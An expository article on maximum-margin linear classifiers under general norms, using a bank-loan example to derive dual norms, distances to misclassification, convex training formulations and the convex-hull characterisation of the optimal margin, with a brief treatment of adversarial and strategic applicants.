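# Maximum-margin linear classifiers under general norms, and how adversaries and strategic agents change the margin

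## Linear classifiers, norms and dual norms

A linear classifier sorts objects into two classes by multiplying each object's features by fixed weights, adding the results and comparing the total with a threshold. Its margin is how far a correctly classified object would have to move before the classifier got it wrong. A maximum-margin classifier makes this distance as large as the data allow. The size of the margin depends on how distance is measured, and its practical value depends on who, if anyone, is moving the objects.

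*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the subject with a bank that receives loan applications. Suppose the bank knows each applicant's savings in thousands of dollars and years in their current job. An applicant with $2,000 and three years has the feature vector x = (2, 3). Each applicant has a true label y, which is +1 if the bank should approve the loan given everything that will happen later, and −1 if it should refuse. The bank cannot see the label on the day of the application, so it needs a rule that predicts it.

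A linear rule consists of weights w and an offset b. With w = (3, 4) and b = −24 the applicant's score is

w·x + b = 3 × savings + 4 × years − 24,

and the predicted label is the sign of the score. (A score of exactly zero counts as +1, a convention that matters once people start aiming for the threshold.) The applicant at (2, 3) scores −6 and the bank refuses. Someone with $4,000 and six years scores +12 and gets the loan.

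The points with score zero form the boundary between approval and refusal. Here the boundary is a straight line from (8, 0) to (0, 6). With three features it would be a plane, and for any number of features it is called a hyperplane. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so changing the direction of w turns it, while changing b shifts it without turning it.

### Separable data and the choice of a hyperplane

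The bank has four past borrowers. The two at (4, 6) and (6, 4) repaid, and the two at (2, 3) and (3, 1) defaulted. Their scores are 12, 10, −6 and −11, so the rule classifies all four correctly. A hyperplane separates the data if every +1 point lies strictly on one side and every −1 point lies strictly on the other. The data are linearly separable if such a hyperplane exists.

Yu (2021) points out in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)* that separability depends only on the weights, because a suitable offset exists exactly when the smallest value of w·x among the +1 points exceeds the largest among the −1 points. For the four borrowers, those values are 34 and 18, so any b strictly between −34 and −18 works. Some data admit no such weights. If the borrowers who repaid were at (1, 1) and (3, 3) and the defaulters at (1, 3) and (3, 1), no straight line could separate them. Yu credits Rosen (1965)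 with an early version of the general test, which is that the data are separable exactly when the convex hulls of the two classes do not meet. The convex hull of a class is the smallest convex set that contains its points. In the inseparable example, the hulls are two line segments that cross at (2, 2).

When one separating hyperplane exists, infinitely many do, because a slight tilt or shift of the first still separates the data. These hyperplanes can differ greatly. For example, a bank that ignored savings and approved everyone with at least three and a half years in the job would also get the four borrowers right. The two rules disagree on a new applicant with $7,000 and one year in the job, whom the first approves with a score of 1 and the second refuses. The bank can't tell from the four records which rule is better, so it needs another criterion, usually the margin.

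Multiplying a point's score by its label gives what Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, call the functional margin, y(w·x + b), which is positive when the rule classifies the point correctly. For the defaulter at (2, 3) it is 6. If the bank doubled every weight and the offset, the functional margin would become 12, but every decision would stay the same. Because rescaling can make the functional margin as large as one likes without changing the classifier, its size alone is not a reliable measure of how safely the rule gets a point right.

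Dividing by the size of w fixes this. Ng and Ma use the ordinary length of the vector, which for (3, 4) is 5, so the result is 6/5 = 1.2. After doubling, it is still 12/10 = 1.2. This quantity is called the geometric margin. (Some authors call the functional margin simply the "margin", and Yu accepts this as long as the size of w stays fixed.) Dividing by the ordinary length is correct when distance means straight-line distance. Any other notion of distance needs a different divisor, and finding it takes two definitions.

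### Norms

Informally, a norm is a function that assigns a length to vectors (El Ghaoui, *Definition*). Formally, it must satisfy three conditions: only the zero vector has length zero; multiplying a vector by a number α multiplies its length by |α|; and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths (the triangle inequality). If an applicant's features change from x to x + v, the distance moved is ||v||.

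An applicant who reports $1,000 more in savings and two more years in the job changes their features by v = (1, 2), with savings in thousands of dollars. The ℓ1 norm adds the absolute changes to give a total of 3. eCampusOntario's *Scalar Product, Norms and Angles* describes this norm as the distance travelled on a rectangular grid. The ℓ2, or Euclidean, norm is the straight-line change, calculated as the square root of the sum of squares, which is √5 or about 2.24. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, which is 2.

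The unit ball of a norm is the set of all moves of length at most 1. *Introduction to Norms* describes the two-dimensional unit balls for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as a diamond, a circle and a square. The diamond has its corners one unit along each axis, the circle passes through those four points, and the square has its corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The diamond lies inside the circle and the circle inside the square. So a person allowed one unit of movement has the most freedom under ℓ∞, where every feature may shift by a full unit at once, and the least under ℓ1, where all the features share one unit. This gap widens with the number of features. With a hundred features, a move of ℓ∞ length 1 can change them by a total of 100.

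All three belong to the family of ℓp norms. For p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. For p below 1, this formula does not define a norm. With p = 1/2, for example, the moves (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their sum (1, 1) has length 4, which violates the triangle inequality.

Choosing the right norm for a problem is largely an empirical matter. An unweighted norm treats $1,000 and one year in a job as equal changes only because income happens to be measured in thousands of dollars and job tenure in years. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured how hard various behaviours are to change, in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that imitated digital credit products, which score borrowers by their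 phone use, and paid participants to alter particular habits, for instance to make more outgoing calls in a week. Outgoing communication was easier to manipulate than incoming, and participants manipulated text messages more than calls, which cost more. The variability of a person's talk time was harder to change than its average. A weighted norm can express such differences by multiplying each change by a weight before combining them, as in a₁|v₁| + a₂|v₂| for weighted ℓ1, with larger weights for features that are harder to change.

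Even a weighted norm makes two simplifying assumptions. It gives v and −v the same length, so raising a feature costs as much as lowering it, and it assigns everyone the same costs, whereas Björkegren and colleagues allow costs to differ between individuals. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) shows why the second assumption matters. It defines a strategic VC-dimension, which governs how many examples a learner needs when people respond to the classifier. For linear classifiers on d features, this dimension is at most d + 1 if everyone faces the same cost of moving, but it can be infinite if costs vary from person to person, even with only two features.

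### The dual norm

The norm says how far an applicant has moved. What the bank needs to know is how much a move of a given length can do to the score. A move v changes the score by w·v, and the offset plays no part. The dual norm of w is the largest such change that one unit of movement can produce:

||w||_* = the largest value of w·v over all v with ||v|| ≤ 1.

Suppose again that w = (3, 4). Under ℓ∞ distance, the applicant can raise each feature by at most one unit, so the best move raises both by one and increases the score by 3 + 4 = 7. Under ℓ2, the best move is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the direction of w and increases the score by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Under ℓ1, the changes to the two features can total at most one unit. A unit of savings adds 3 points and a unit of years adds 4, so the applicant should put the whole unit into years, and the dual norm is 4.

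The numbers 7, 5 and 4 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the vector (3, 4). In general, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. VinUniversity's *Dual norm* (2023) shows that, when some weights are negative, the maximum for ℓ∞ is reached by shifting every feature by one unit in the direction of its weight's sign. If the bank also counted missed payments, with a negative weight, the applicant would report fewer of them. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University give the general rule that ℓp is dual to ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the dual of ℓ3 is ℓ3/2. Taking the dual twice returns the original norm.

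The dual of a weighted norm divides by the weights. If distance is a₁|v₁| + a₂|v₂|, the dual norm of w is the larger of |w₁|/a₁ and |w₂|/a₂. Suppose an extra year in the job is twice as hard to fake as an extra $1,000 in savings, so that the weights are 1 for savings and 2 for years. The dual norm of (3, 4) then falls from 4 to 3, the larger of 3/1 and 4/2, and the applicant's best move switches from years to savings. For a weighted Euclidean distance √(a₁v₁² + a₂v₂²), the dual is √(w₁²/a₁ + w₂²/a₂). The estimator that Björkegren and colleagues built for their app similarly weights each predictor by the inverse of the matrix of manipulation costs.

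One inequality follows directly from the definition. Any nonzero move v, divided by its own length, is a move of length 1, so it cannot raise the score by more than ||w||_*. Multiplying back by ||v|| gives

w·v ≤ ||w||_* ||v||.

For ℓ2 this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and VinUniversity presents the general form as an extension of it. It gives a lower bound on how much the features must change to change the score by a given amount. The applicant at (2, 3) is 6 points short. With w = (3, 4), closing that gap requires a change of at least 6/7 (about 0.86) in some feature, a straight-line change of at least 6/5 = 1.2, and a total change across the features of at least 6/4 = 1.5.

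This supplies the missing divisor. For a general distance norm the geometric margin is y(w·x + b)/||w||_*, and when it is positive it equals the distance from x to the nearest point with a score of zero or of the wrong sign. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used the same pairing early on, measuring the distance from points to a plane in an arbitrary norm and searching for the plane's weights among vectors of dual norm 1. (In Yu's notes the symbols are the other way round: the plain ||·|| is the norm of the weights, and distance has the marked symbol ||·||°.)

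### Adversaries and strategic agents

An adversary moves a point to make the classifier wrong in either direction. In lending, for example, it gains as much when a good borrower is refused as when a bad one is approved. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, describe this as a zero-sum game, in which the learner loses whatever the adversary gains.

A strategic agent wants the label +1, whatever its true label, and will move to get it if the cost of moving is low enough. The model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, so parents buy many books that go unread.

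The attic does not change the child's ability, and a false report in the loan example does not change the true label. Adversaries and strategic agents differ most over people who deserve approval. An adversary would push the reliable borrower at (6, 4) below the line, but that borrower, acting in their own interest, has no reason to go there. This is why *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) observes that strategic behaviour harms the learner only on points whose true label is −1.

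Sundaram and colleagues fit both into one model by giving each point a number r, the value it places on being classified +1 rather than −1. If r is zero for every point, no point moves and the problem is ordinary classification. If r is 1 for every point, all the points are the strategic agents just described. If each point prefers the opposite of its true label, the points are adversaries. Preferences can also be mixed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when simple rules decided who qualified for a test, people who could work from home or had paid leave wanted to qualify, while some low-income workers without leave preferred not to because they feared losing their pay.

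## The distance from a point to the misclassification region

The borrower with $6,000 in savings and four years in the job repaid the loan, and the bank's rule approves them with a score of 10. The safety of that decision depends on the smallest change in the borrower's features that would turn it into a refusal.

For a point with label y, the misclassification region is the set of all feature vectors x' with y(w·x' + b) ≤ 0. For this borrower, it is the line where the score is zero and everything on the refusal side of that line. The distance from x to the region is the smallest value of ||x' − x|| over all x' in it. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) define this distance for every kind of classifier and call it the margin, or distance to misclassification.

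The region includes the line, even though the bank approves an applicant who scores exactly zero. Including the line guarantees that a nearest point exists. It doesn't change the distance, because every point on the line has points the bank refuses arbitrarily close to it.

### The formula and its proof

For any w other than zero, the distance is

max{0, y(w·x + b)/||w||_*}.

The proof first shows that no shorter move can reach the region, then gives a move of exactly this length that does.

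Write m for the functional margin y(w·x + b). If m is zero or negative, x already lies in the region and the distance is zero. Suppose instead that m is positive, and take any x' in the region. Since y(w·x' + b) is at most zero, subtracting it from m cannot make m smaller, so

m ≤ y(w·x + b) − y(w·x' + b) = y w·(x − x') ≤ ||w||_* ||x − x'||.

The offset cancels in the middle, and the last step uses the dual-norm inequality. Dividing by ||w||_* shows that every point of the region is at least m/||w||_* away from x.

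The second step uses the steepest direction v(w), a move of length 1 that raises the score by the full ||w||_*. A borrower with label +1 reaches the region by going the opposite way, and a defaulter with label −1 by going along it. Both cases fit into

x' = x − y (m/||w||_*) v(w).

The original score is ym, and this move changes it by −ym, so x' has score zero and lies in the region. The move has length m/||w||_* because v(w) has length 1. The distance therefore equals the lower bound.

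Cobzaş (2002), in *Phelps Type Duality Results in Best Approximation*, uses the same two steps for spaces that may be infinite-dimensional. In infinite dimensions, a steepest direction may not exist, because moves of length 1 can approach the maximum without reaching it. When none exists, the formula still gives the distance, but no point off the hyperplane has a nearest point on it. With finitely many features, a steepest direction always exists.

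### One borrower, three distances

The arithmetic is simpler if the bank records savings and years as differences from $4,000 and three years. The borrower is then at x = (2, 1). The weights are still w = (3, 4), and the offset becomes b = 0 because 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 cancels the old −24. The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, as before, and the label is y = +1.

| Distance norm | Dual norm of w | Steepest direction | Distance | Nearest point |
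|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, 1) | 10/4 = 2.5 | (2, −1.5) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10/5 = 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (1, 1) | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (4/7, −3/7) |

Each nearest point has score zero. For ℓ2, for example, 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The nearest point is where a ball of the chosen norm, growing around (2, 1), first touches the line. The circle touches it where the radius is perpendicular to the line, and the diamond and the square each touch it at a corner.

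The nearest point under one norm is generally not the nearest under another. The shortest Euclidean move lowers savings by 1.2 and years by 1.6. Its ℓ1 length is 2.8, more than the minimum of 2.5, and its ℓ∞ length is 1.6, more than the minimum of 10/7.

The shortest ℓ1 move changes only years, the feature with the larger weight, because the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The shortest ℓ∞ move changes every feature with a nonzero weight by the same amount, because the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change alone.

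The other ℓp norms lie between these extremes. For p above 1, the steepest direction changes each feature in proportion to |w_i| raised to the power 1/(p − 1), with the sign of w_i. With p = 2 the changes are proportional to the weights, and with p = 3 their sizes are proportional to the square roots of |w_i|. As p grows, the power approaches zero and the changes become nearly equal in size. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the change concentrates on the feature with the largest |w_i|.

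### Misclassified points, zero weights and ties

Suppose the borrower at (2, 1) had defaulted, so that y = −1. The rule still approves them, which is now a mistake. The Euclidean geometric margin is −2, where the 2 is how far the borrower would have to move for the rule to be right. The distance to the misclassification region is 0 because the borrower is already inside it. This distance is 0 for every misclassified point, so only the signed margin distinguishes a near miss from a gross error.

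The formula is undefined when w = 0 because its divisor is zero. Every applicant then has the score b, whatever their features. If b is positive, the rule approves everyone. Defaulters are already misclassified, so their distance is zero. For borrowers who repay, the misclassification region is empty, so their distance is infinite by convention. If b is negative, the two distances are swapped. In their model of applicants who seek approval, Shen and colleagues separately treat the case where w = 0 and b is negative, in which no change of features can obtain approval.

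*A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy* (Rifkin, Pontil and Verri, 1999) shows that training a support vector machine, the standard method for finding a large-margin hyperplane, can return w = 0 on some inseparable data. The classifier then gives every point the same label.

A third complication is that the nearest point may not be unique when a norm's ball has flat faces, as the diamond and the square do. If the weights were (4, 4), the borrower at (2, 1) would have a score of 12 and an ℓ1 distance of 12/4 = 3. Lowering savings by 3 reaches the line at (−1, 1), lowering years by 3 reaches it at (2, −2), and splitting the 3 units between the two reaches it somewhere on the segment between those points. Every point on that segment is a nearest point, because a whole side of the diamond lies along the line. The ℓ∞ norm produces ties when a weight is zero. With w = (3, 0) the distance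 is 2, and while savings fall by 2, years may change by up to 2 in either direction. The ℓ2 ball is round, so the nearest point under that norm is always unique.

When several directions tie for steepest, the distance is the same along each, but where the point ends up depends on which one is used. Shen and colleagues therefore assume that the learner and the applicants both know which steepest direction v(w) the applicants will use.

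### Weighted, fixed and one-way features

Weighting the norm changes only the divisor and the steepest direction. If years count double under ℓ1, the divisor falls from 4 to 3, so the borrower's distance rises from 2.5 to 10/3. The nearest point is (−4/3, 1), which differs from x only in savings. A weighted Euclidean norm changes both features. For √(v₁² + 4v₂²), the dual norm of w is √(9 + 16/4) = √13, and the distance is about 2.77. Each feature's change is proportional to w_i divided by the coefficient of v_i², here 3/1 and 4/4, so savings fall three times as far as years.

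Some features are fixed. Suppose the bank takes years in the job from the employer's records. The borrower's four years still contribute to the score, but only savings can change it, so the maximum that defines the dual norm should cover only moves in savings. That maximum is 3 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so the distance is 10/3 in each case. A weighted norm gives the same result in the limit as the weight on years goes to infinity, because that feature's contribution to the dual norm goes to zero. If the classifier gave every movable feature zero weight, no move could change the decision and the distance would be infinite.

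Limits on a feature's range can also make the formula underestimate the distance. Take an applicant with $9,000 and one year in the job, whose score under the original rule is 7. The ℓ1 formula gives 7/4 = 1.75, but lowering years by 1.75 would leave the applicant with −0.75 years. The shortest possible move lowers years by 1, to zero, and savings by 1, for a total of 2. The formula still gives a lower bound under such limits, and it is exact when at least one of the nearest points, ignoring the limits, is a feature vector that someone could have.

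Inventing savings may also be harder than hiding them, which no norm can represent. *Optimal expected-distance separating halfspace* (Carrizosa and Plastria, 2004) allows for such differences by measuring length with a gauge, whose unit ball can be any closed, bounded, convex set with the origin in its interior. The ball may therefore extend further in one direction than in the opposite one. The polar gauge of w replaces the dual norm and is again the largest value of w·v over v in the unit ball. Because the ball may be asymmetric, w and −w can have different polar gauges. Carrizosa and Plastria divide by the polar gauge of −w when a point must lower its score to cross, and by the polar gauge of w when it must raise its score.

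Suppose we measure distance by adding 2 for each unit a feature rises and 1 for each unit it falls. The borrower at (2, 1) must lose 10 points. Lowering years removes 4 points per unit of distance, so the distance is 2.5. A defaulter at (−2, −1) has a score of −10 and must gain 10 points. Raising years adds 4 points for 2 units of distance, or 2 points per unit, so the distance is 5. Both scores are 10 points from the threshold, but the defaulter is twice as far from misclassification. *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces* (2010) likewise uses one formula for points above the hyperplane and another for points below it.

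### Absorbing the offset into the weights

A common shortcut is to append a constant feature equal to 1 to every point and treat b as its weight. The score becomes a single product, (w, b)·(x, 1), and every decision stays the same. But applying the distance formula to these longer vectors changes the distances, because the divisor becomes the dual norm of (w, b) instead of the dual norm of w.

In the original units, the borrower is at (6, 4) and the rule has b = −24. The correct Euclidean distance is 10/5 = 2. Including the constant feature makes the divisor √(9 + 16 + 576), about 24.5, and the result 0.41. The ℓ∞ distance falls from 10/7 to 10/31, and the ℓ1 distance from 2.5 to 10/24. The distances shrink because the longer formula allows moves in the constant feature. When b is large, these moves change the score most per unit of distance, but no borrower can make them.

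How much the shortcut understates the distance depends on which values of savings and years the bank records as zero. If the bank records them as differences from $4,000 and three years, b is zero and the shortcut gives the correct distance of 2, although the borrower, the line and the true distance have not changed. Under ℓ1 distance, the shortcut is also correct whenever |b| is no larger than the largest absolute weight. A learner that ranked hyperplanes by the understated distance would tend to favour those that pass near the origin, even though the origin is an arbitrary choice. Treating the constant as a feature that cannot move fixes this by removing b from the divisor.

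### Nonlinear classifiers

Ho-Nguyen and Wright's definition also applies to curved boundaries, but the proof above requires a linear score because it relies on a given move changing the score by the same amount wherever it starts. For a nonlinear classifier, that amount depends on the starting point, so no single divisor converts every score to a distance.

For a nonlinear classifier, dividing the score by its local rate of change can underestimate or overestimate the distance to the misclassification region. Suppose the score is x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is positive outside the unit circle and negative inside it. A point with label +1 at (3, 0) has a score of 8, and near that point the score changes by at most about 6 per unit of Euclidean distance. Dividing 8 by 6 gives an estimate of 1.33, but the distance to the circle is 2. A point with label −1 at (0.5, 0) has a score of −0.75 and a local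 rate of 1, which gives an estimate of 0.75, but the distance is 0.5.

For a circular boundary, geometry gives the distance directly. For most nonlinear classifiers the distance has no closed form, and finding the nearest misclassified point requires a numerical search. Part of the linear argument still gives a lower bound. If the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance, a point with functional margin m is at least m/L from misclassification, though the true distance may be much larger.

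### Mangasarian's criterion for inseparable data

The formula for the distance to a hyperplane is older than its use in classification. In *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces*, Cobzaş calls the version for ordinary norms the Arzelá formula and describes it as well known. Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, credit Mangasarian's 1997 report with apparently the first explicit use of the formula in linear classification. Mangasarian's 1999 journal article contrasts the exact formula with earlier methods, which minimised substitutes for distance.

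For data that no hyperplane separates, Mangasarian proposed choosing the hyperplane that minimises the sum of its distances to the misclassified points. A point on the wrong side contributes −y(w·x + b)/||w||_*, and a point on the right side contributes nothing.

In the earlier example, no line can separate the borrowers at (1, 1) and (3, 3), who repaid, from those at (1, 3) and (3, 1), who defaulted. The line through the two defaulters, with approval above it, leaves only (1, 1) on the wrong side, at a Euclidean distance of √2. A vertical line through (1, 1) and (1, 3) leaves one of the other two on the wrong side at distance 2. Checking lines through pairs of points is enough, because Carrizosa and Plastria proved that, with d features and a single norm, some optimal hyperplane passes through d of the data points (in general position). The minimum over the six lines here is √2. With n points,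 this search takes time of order n^(d+1), which is manageable for two or three features but not for twenty.

Because rescaling w and b changes nothing, one can fix ||w||_* = 1 and minimise the sum of the shortfalls −y(w·x + b). Without this constraint, shrinking w and b would shrink every shortfall, and the minimum would be the useless solution w = 0, b = 0. Audet and colleagues note that this solution had been a problem in several earlier formulations.

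The constraint also makes the problem hard for most norms. The sum of shortfalls is convex, but the set of weights with dual norm 1 is the surface of a ball, which is not convex. Plastria, De Bruyne and Carrizosa (2007), in *Alternating local search based VNS for linear classification*, report that the criterion has very many local optima. On a dataset of 214 glass samples with nine features, the best of the grid-based searches they compared ended, on average, at a value more than four times the true minimum.

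ℓ1 distance is the exception. Its dual norm is ℓ∞, so the weights lie on the surface of a cube, which has 2d flat faces. On each face one weight is fixed at 1 or −1 and the others range between those values. Minimising the sum there is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that computers solve quickly. Mangasarian solves all 2d of them and keeps the best result. For ℓ∞ distance the corresponding surface has 2^d faces, and for ℓ2 it is curved. Mangasarian showed that for every ℓp distance with p above 1, including ℓ∞, a related yes-or-no problem is NP-complete, which means that a method solving it in polynomial time would do the same for a large class of problems for which nobody knows such a method.

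Mangasarian and Shiau (1986), in *A Variable-Complexity Norm Maximization Problem*, had already found the source of the difficulty. Minimising the ratio of total shortfall to ||w||_* is equivalent to fixing the shortfall and maximising ||w||_*, and they studied how hard it is to find the longest vector in a region with flat sides. They rewrote the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums as a problem of this kind. Each number gets an entry between −1 and 1, and the products of the numbers and their entries must add up to zero. With n numbers, the ℓ1 norm of the entries reaches n only if every entry is 1 or −1, and such entries correspond exactly to equal splits. Finding the largest ℓ∞ norm is much easier, because only one entry has to be large and each can be tested separately.

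Audet and colleagues nevertheless solved moderate-sized problems exactly. With 2,000 points, their method for ℓ∞ distance took under a second on average with four features and about 22 minutes with 13. For ℓ2 it took five seconds with four features and over ten hours with 11. They also compared the hyperplanes for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on held-out data from six public datasets. On five datasets, the average accuracies for the three norms differed by no more than four percentage points. On the sixth, which had only 74 patients, accuracy ranged from 57% for ℓ2 to 70% for ℓ1. On this evidence, the norm affects computing time far more than accuracy, and ℓ1 is a sensible default for large problems.

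Mangasarian (2003), in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming*, avoids the hard constraint by changing the criterion. The new criterion uses two planes parallel to the boundary, where the score is 1 and −1, which are 2/||w||_* apart. Each point whose functional margin is below 1 contributes its distance from the plane for its own class, and the criterion divides the sum of these distances by the gap between the planes. Both the sum and the gap have ||w||_* as a divisor, so it cancels, leaving a single linear programme whatever the norm. However, w = 0 can again be a solution. It is the only solution when there is one feature, with defaulters at 1 and 2 and good borrowers at −1, 0 and 4. Averaging the errors within each class before adding them gives a usable classifier for that example.

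When the data are separable, every separating hyperplane has a total distance of zero under Mangasarian's original criterion, so the criterion does not determine which one to use. The usual choice is the one whose distance to the nearest point is largest.

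## Finding the hyperplane with the largest margin

Under the bank's rule with w = (3, 4) and b = −24, the Euclidean geometric margins of the four past borrowers are 2.4 and 2 for the two who repaid, and 1.2 and 2.2 for the two who defaulted. A rule's margin on a whole dataset is the smallest of these, here 1.2. The maximum-margin classifier makes that smallest value as large as possible:

γ* = the largest value, over all w ≠ 0 and all b, of the smallest y(w·x + b)/||w||_* in the data.

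Changing the offset b alone gives part of the possible improvement. For a given w, the best boundary lies halfway between the smallest w·x among the +1 points and the largest among the −1 points. Shen and colleagues write the smallest functional margin as half the gap between those two values, minus the distance from b to the offset that puts the boundary halfway. With w = (3, 4), the two values are 34 and 18, so half the gap is 8 and the best offset is −26. The current offset, −24, is off by 2, so the smallest functional margin is 6. Changing b to −26 raises it to 8 and the geometric margin from 1.2 to 8/5 = 1.6. Any further gain requires turning the line. The best line is savings + years = 7.5, with a margin of about 1.77.

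### Two convex forms

γ* is hard to compute directly from its definition because the definition contains a ratio and infinitely many pairs (w, b) describe the same hyperplane. Fixing the scale of w and b solves both problems, and there are two natural ways to do this.

One choice sets ||w||_* = 1 and maximises the smallest functional margin. Yu notes that Rosen's 1965 paper contains the same formulation. This is the same non-convex constraint as in Mangasarian's criterion, but here we can replace the surface of the dual-norm ball with the whole ball without changing the answer:

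maximise the smallest y(w·x + b) subject to ||w||_* ≤ 1.

If some w inside the ball gives a positive smallest functional margin, dividing w and b by ||w||_* increases that margin, so the maximum must lie on the surface. Because the objective is the smallest of several linear functions, it is concave. The whole ball is convex, so every local maximum over it is also a global maximum.

If the data are inseparable, the maximum is zero, reached at w = 0 and b = 0, so the calculation also tests for separability. If every record has the same label, there is no maximum, because b can grow without limit.

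The other choice sets the smallest functional margin to 1. The geometric margin is then 1/||w||_*, and making it large means making ||w||_* small:

minimise ||w||_* subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every point.

Requiring every functional margin to be at least 1 is enough, because if they all exceeded 1, shrinking w and b slightly would lower the norm and still satisfy the constraints. Yu credits this form to Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992). Any positive number could replace the 1, but zero could not, since w = 0 would then satisfy every constraint. If the data are not linearly separable, no w and b satisfy the constraints.

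Dividing the solution of the first form by γ* gives the solution of the second. For the four borrowers under Euclidean distance, this is w = (0.4, 0.4) and b = −3. The two who repaid score 1, and the two who defaulted score −1 and −1.4. No borrower lies between the planes where the score is 1 and −1, which are 2/||w||_* apart, or twice γ*. Some sources, including the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025), call this full distance the width of the margin, so published margins can differ by a factor of two.

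### Linear, quadratic and conic programmes

The constraints of the second form are all linear in w and b, so the norm alone determines the type of problem. Under ℓ1 distance, ||w||_* is the largest absolute weight. We can minimise it with a linear programme by adding a variable t, requiring −t ≤ w_j ≤ t for every feature j, and minimising t. Under ℓ∞ distance, ||w||_* is the sum of the absolute weights, so the linear programme gives each feature its own bound t_j and minimises the sum of the bounds. The same approach works for weighted versions of these norms and for any norm whose unit ball has only flat faces.

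Under ℓ2 distance, minimising ||w|| is equivalent to minimising half its square, which gives a quadratic programme. Pedroso and Murata (1999), in *Optimisation on support vector machines*, timed training under all three norms on four benchmark datasets with the same general-purpose solver. Training took 9% to 76% as long for ℓ1 distance as for ℓ2, and 17% to 80% as long for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2. They expected a specialised linear-programming solver to widen the gap. Test accuracy on each dataset differed by less than one percentage point across the norms.

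The remaining ℓp norms lead to conic programmes. Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía (2020), in *On ℓp-Support Vector Machines and Multidimensional Kernels*, reduce them to constraints that standard solvers accept. Take ℓ3 distance, whose dual norm is ℓ3/2. The problem needs a variable u that is at least |w_j| to the power 3/2. Let v be at least |w_j|, add another variable z, with u and z non-negative, and require

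uz ≥ v² and v ≥ z².

Squaring the first inequality and applying the second gives v⁴ ≤ u²z² ≤ u²v, so u² ≥ v³, as needed. Each inequality is a second-order cone constraint, meaning it bounds a Euclidean length by a linear expression. For example, uz ≥ v² holds exactly when the vector (2v, u − z) has length at most u + z.

If the norm on the weights has exponent r/s in lowest terms, the construction in *On the Complexity of p-Order Cone Programs* (Blanco, Magron and Martínez-Antón, 2025) uses log₂ r of these constraints per feature, rounded up, so the number grows slowly with the numerator. In practice, solvers compute an approximate answer to high accuracy, which takes far less computation than deciding exactly whether such a programme has a solution. The paper's general bound on the work for the exact decision grows exponentially with the number of features.

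### The distance between the convex hulls

The largest margin, γ*, is half the shortest distance between the convex hull of the +1 points and the convex hull of the −1 points, measured in the distance norm. It can therefore also be found without searching over hyperplanes.

One half of the proof shows that no hyperplane can do better. Take any w with ||w||_* = 1 and any b, and let δ be the smallest functional margin. Every point p in the +1 hull is a weighted average of +1 points, so its score is at least δ. Every point q in the −1 hull likewise has a score of at most −δ. Subtracting the scores and applying the dual-norm inequality gives

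2δ ≤ w·(p − q) ≤ ||p − q||.

This holds for every p and q, including the closest pair, so δ is at most half the distance between the hulls.

The other half shows that the best hyperplane reaches this limit. Shen and colleagues start from the solution (w, b) of the first convex form and consider the tight points, whose functional margin is exactly γ*. Because (w, b) is optimal, no small permitted change in w and b can increase the functional margins of all the tight points at once. It follows from convex analysis that there are non-negative numbers λ_i, one for each tight point, that add up to 1 and satisfy two conditions.

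The first condition comes from b. Raising b increases the margins of the +1 points and decreases those of the −1 points by the same amount, so the λ_i must total 1/2 in each class for no change in b to help. The second condition comes from w. Let u be the sum of λ_i y_i x_i over the tight points. Then w must have the largest inner product with u of any vector in the dual-norm ball, so w·u = ||u||.

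Doubling the λ_i makes them add up to 1 within each class. They then define a weighted average x+ of the tight +1 points and a weighted average x− of the tight −1 points, with u = (x+ − x−)/2. Since averaging preserves the score, x+ scores γ* and x− scores −γ*. Their difference gives

2γ* = w·(x+ − x−) = ||x+ − x−||,

so the margin is half the distance between x+ and x−. Adding the two scores gives the offset, b = −w·(x+ + x−)/2, which means that the boundary passes through the midpoint of the segment between them.

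For the four borrowers under Euclidean distance, x− is the defaulter at (2, 3), and x+ is (4.5, 5.5), three quarters of (4, 6) plus one quarter of (6, 4). The distance between them is 5/√2, about 3.54, and the margin is half of that, 1.77. The line savings + years = 7.5 is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. Under other norms the boundary still passes through the midpoint, but it need not be perpendicular to the segment.

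Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000), in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*, proved this equivalence for the standard 2-norm and 1-norm machines. Ho-Nguyen, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates*, extended it to every strictly convex, differentiable norm by working from the second convex form. They call x+ and x− dual certificates because the distance between them certifies the largest possible margin. Yu derives the same result for any norm by swapping the order of a maximum and a minimum.

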